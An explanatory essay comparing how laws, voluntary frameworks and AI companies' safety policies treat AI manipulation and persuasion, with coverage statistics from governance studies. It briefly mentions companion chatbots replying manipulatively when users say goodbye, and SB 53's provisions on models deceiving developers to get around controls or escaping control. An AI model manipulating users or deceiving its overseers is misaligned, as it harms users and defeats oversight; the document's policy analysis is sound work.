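American and Chinese rules treat manipulation in several different ways, and few of them ban it.

| Rule | Status | Treatment of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Binding | Banned if significant harm is likely |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with binding duties | Assessed and reported to the AI Office |
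| NIST AI 600-1 | Voluntary | No heading of its own; parts of it assessed under two others |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Mostly left out |
| New York and California laws on companion chatbots | Binding | Users told that the chatbot is not human |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Voluntary | Parts of it assessed under several headings |

NIST AI 600-1 (2024) applies the US government's voluntary risk framework to generative AI. It lists 12 risks in alphabetical order, and manipulation is not among them. Disinformation comes under "information integrity", while excessive trust and emotional attachment come under "human-AI configuration". The document partly makes up for this by suggesting many actions, from which Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 203 mitigations in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*. But organisations may choose which of these to adopt, and a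 company looking for advice on manipulation has to know to check both headings.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing something on the law's list, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

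Most manipulation fails at least one of SB 53's tests. A propaganda campaign that swings an election kills nobody directly, and emotional dependence on chatbots builds up over millions of conversations instead of in a single incident. The listed crimes include theft by deception, so a model that defrauded people of over $1 billion by itself in one scheme would count, though a human gang that used AI to do the same would not. The law also requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, but it mostly leaves out deception of the public.

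A legal threshold based on deaths or property loss follows naturally from ranking risks by worst case, and it is easy to defend because few people object to preventing mass death. But it can exclude a risk that a list of catastrophes includes. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues listed persuasive AI as a possible cause of permanent dictatorship, but the threshold does not count lost freedom.

Laws on companion chatbots start with harm to individuals. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to make clear that the chatbot is not human. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours of continued use, and California requires the same for children. An early version of the California bill would also have required operators to take steps against rewarding users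 at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do to keep people playing. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

That provision would have dealt with manipulation more directly than anything in the final law. Disclosure helps when a chatbot poses as a person, but it doesn't help much against flattery or guilt. Users of companion apps generally know they are talking to software, and many of the apps still replied manipulatively when simulated users in a study by De Freitas and colleagues said goodbye. A reminder every three hours might at least interrupt a very long conversation.

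A national standards committee published China's framework as guidance in September 2025. The framework separates risks in the technology itself, risks in its use and wider effects on society. It mentions both AI-driven influence on public opinion and dependence on human-like chatbots. It suggests grading risks by the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. A simple companion app with a huge audience could therefore get a high grade, although it would probably fall below any threshold based on a model's ability. In December 2025, China's internet regulator went further and published draft rules that would forbid human-like chatbots from manipulating users emotionally.

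### Company thresholds

Several AI companies publish frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the safeguards the companies will add if a model reaches a given level of ability, called a capability threshold. The companies disagree about whether persuasion needs a threshold.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. Each had four levels, and OpenAI committed not to release a model that remained above "medium" after safeguards. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low for the other three. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead handle that risk through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations.

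Under the new version, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion could fail on severity, since nobody has seen AI persuasion cause harm close to that scale. It could also fail the last criterion, because its effects usually build up slowly. Measurability is less of a problem, because researchers have since run large experiments.

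A defender of the decision could argue that a threshold for the most capable models may not prevent much, because small open models can also be persuasive and a propagandist doesn't need OpenAI's latest product. Rules on behaviour and investigations of misuse also address manipulation that actually happens, whatever the model's level of ability.

The weakness of this defence is that neither alternative measures how persuasive a new model is before its release. A ban on campaigning restrains customers, and an investigation begins after the misuse. Dropping the category also removed a public promise, since OpenAI can now release a far more persuasive model without having to explain under its framework why it considers the risk acceptable. The requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable also makes it harder to include damage that builds up until it is hard to reverse, which is the kind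 Kasirzadeh and others worry about.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways reasonably expected to cause severe additional harm. The company said the addition built on its research into the mechanisms of manipulation and described its approach as exploratory. Its experiments on policy, finance and health, described earlier, were a way to measure a model's ability to manipulate people.

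The definition leaves a lot to the company's judgement because it puts no numbers on "substantially" or "severe". If a chatbot gets more people in an experiment to stake a $1 bonus on an imaginary fund, the company has to decide what that implies for a nation's savings. DeepMind also classes the threshold under misuse, which does not obviously cover a product that learns to exploit its users without anyone intending it. Even a vague threshold, though, obliges the company to run the tests and reach a view.

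Anthropic took a third position in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It recognised that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but said that the ability was not well enough understood to include in its commitments. The policy set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI that can do AI research. Anthropic separately forbids customers to use Claude for influence operations and deception, and it publishes reports when it finds such misuse, including one on the 100 fake personas. Its reason for leaving persuasion out made sense in 2024 but is weaker now that there is far more research on persuasion in conversation, although the link between laboratory effects and serious harm is still poorly understood.

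All three companies signed the EU's Code, so they must assess harmful manipulation for the European market regardless of their own frameworks. The Code's four named risks almost exactly match the four categories in OpenAI's 2023 framework. This could be a coincidence, since many lists include these dangers, but regulators now ask OpenAI about a risk it used to track by choice.

### Whether policymakers use the catalogues

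MIT's governance map is the largest study of how official documents relate to a catalogue. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), a notice from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, researchers used a language model to match more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents to several taxonomies, including the MIT risk categories. The documents come from the center's archive, and most are American.

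*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses these data to examine 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. It counts a document as giving a risk "good coverage" if the document sets out specific measures against that risk, typically in at least a paragraph. The table shows the seven subdomains in which manipulation can appear and, for comparison, the most frequently mentioned risk, security weaknesses in AI systems.

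| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 130 | 19% | 50 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 12% | 24 |
| Loss of human agency | 64 | 9% | 16 |
| Loss of consensus reality | 41 | 6% | 12 |
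| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |

Fraud and disinformation come first among the seven, and documents that mention them are more likely to give details. Both usually have a human culprit, and governments have long had laws against fraud. Loss of consensus reality gets much less attention, although it was among the five risks that most concerned the experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey. Hung and colleagues suggest more generally that documents describe risks in more detail when they fit an established category of regulation, and in less detail when the harm is indirect or cumulative and nobody is clearly responsible.

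These counts measure what officials write about, not what the law requires. The 684 documents include proposals that never passed and exclude general laws, such as fraud statutes, even if prosecutors use them against AI scams. The model that classified the documents had been compared with human reviewers on only six of them.

Hung and colleagues also compared the documents with experts' views of which sectors of the economy are most vulnerable. Experts rated finance and insurance extremely vulnerable to fraud and targeted manipulation, the top of a five-point scale, but only 20% of the documents on that risk mention finance. To calculate the gap, the researchers convert the rating to a number from 0 to 1 and subtract the share of documents that mention the sector. A rating of 5 and a share of 20% give a gap of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The researchers rightly warn that the gap does not measure missing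 regulation. For example, a law against deepfakes in elections would widen it, even though such a law has no reason to mention banks.

Researchers applied the MIT categories to the documents after officials had written them, so a match on the map shows only that a document and the catalogue deal with the same subject, not that anyone in government used the catalogue. Citations are better evidence of use. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page reports more than 360 citations of its work, including in the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report, and mentions talks at NIST and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These show that official advisers and agencies know about the catalogue, but not that it changed a rule, and the page names no law that it changed.

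Ideas from catalogues may reach government more effectively through the people who work on them than through citations. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped lead the World Internet Conference's assessment, chairs the scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI Act. Risto Uuk wrote the Future of Life Institute's 2022 paper on Article 5 and later led the taxonomy of systemic risks. Two of the changes that critics wanted, according to the 2022 paper, are in the final Act, which covers unintended effects and recognises more kinds of vulnerability. The paper may have influenced these changes, but many organisations made similar demands to the European Parliament, and its members had their own reasons for wanting them.

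Laws can also shape the catalogues. Zeng and colleagues, for example, built AIR 2024 from government rules and company policies. Lawmakers who consult such a list may be reading their own earlier decisions, presented as an independent account of the risks.

### When a list becomes a checklist

Companies find lists convenient because they can assign a control to each entry. Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, used the MIT repository to help build a framework that connects more than 100 regulations with over 80 risk scenarios and 100 controls. A compliance officer with such a tool is less likely to forget a risk, but may treat it as dealt with once the form is complete.

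Hung and colleagues raise the same worry about governments. They found that, for any given risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it set out detailed measures against it. They suggest that some of this could be "symbolic governance", which acknowledges risks without creating enforceable duties. They add that brevity alone does not prove this, because regulators may want to stay flexible.

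Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 laws, standards and other instruments on how well they cover 29 risks, from 0 if the instrument ignores the risk to 3 if it has both measures and enforcement. The average was 0.64. A narrow, effective law could average as low as a broad, ineffective one, because an instrument that fully governed six of the risks and ignored the other 23 would average 18 / 29, or 0.62. Franklin's finding that enforcement is almost absent is more informative than the average.

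Checklists work especially poorly against manipulation because a company can follow the wording without changing the effect. A company required to disclose that a chatbot is artificial can add a label and keep the flattery. If testers count manipulative phrases, developers can train the model to avoid them, but this may not reduce its influence, since Akbulut and colleagues found no simple relationship between the number of cues and how much people changed their minds. A rule based on effects is harder to meet with superficial changes, but it requires experiments with people and data on real use. These cost more than completing a form, and companies largely control them.

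Without a list, however, companies choose which risks to examine, and OpenAI's decision on persuasion shows that they may choose differently from regulators. Because the Code names harmful manipulation, a signatory cannot quietly drop it. The better criticism is that the most demanding parts of the EU's rules rest on companies' own declarations. Three organisations and several researchers and politicians make this complaint in the open letter that Uuk describes, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. For manipulation, officials would have to run their own persuasion trials or look at samples of real conversations, which would be hard for a unit that started with 36 people.
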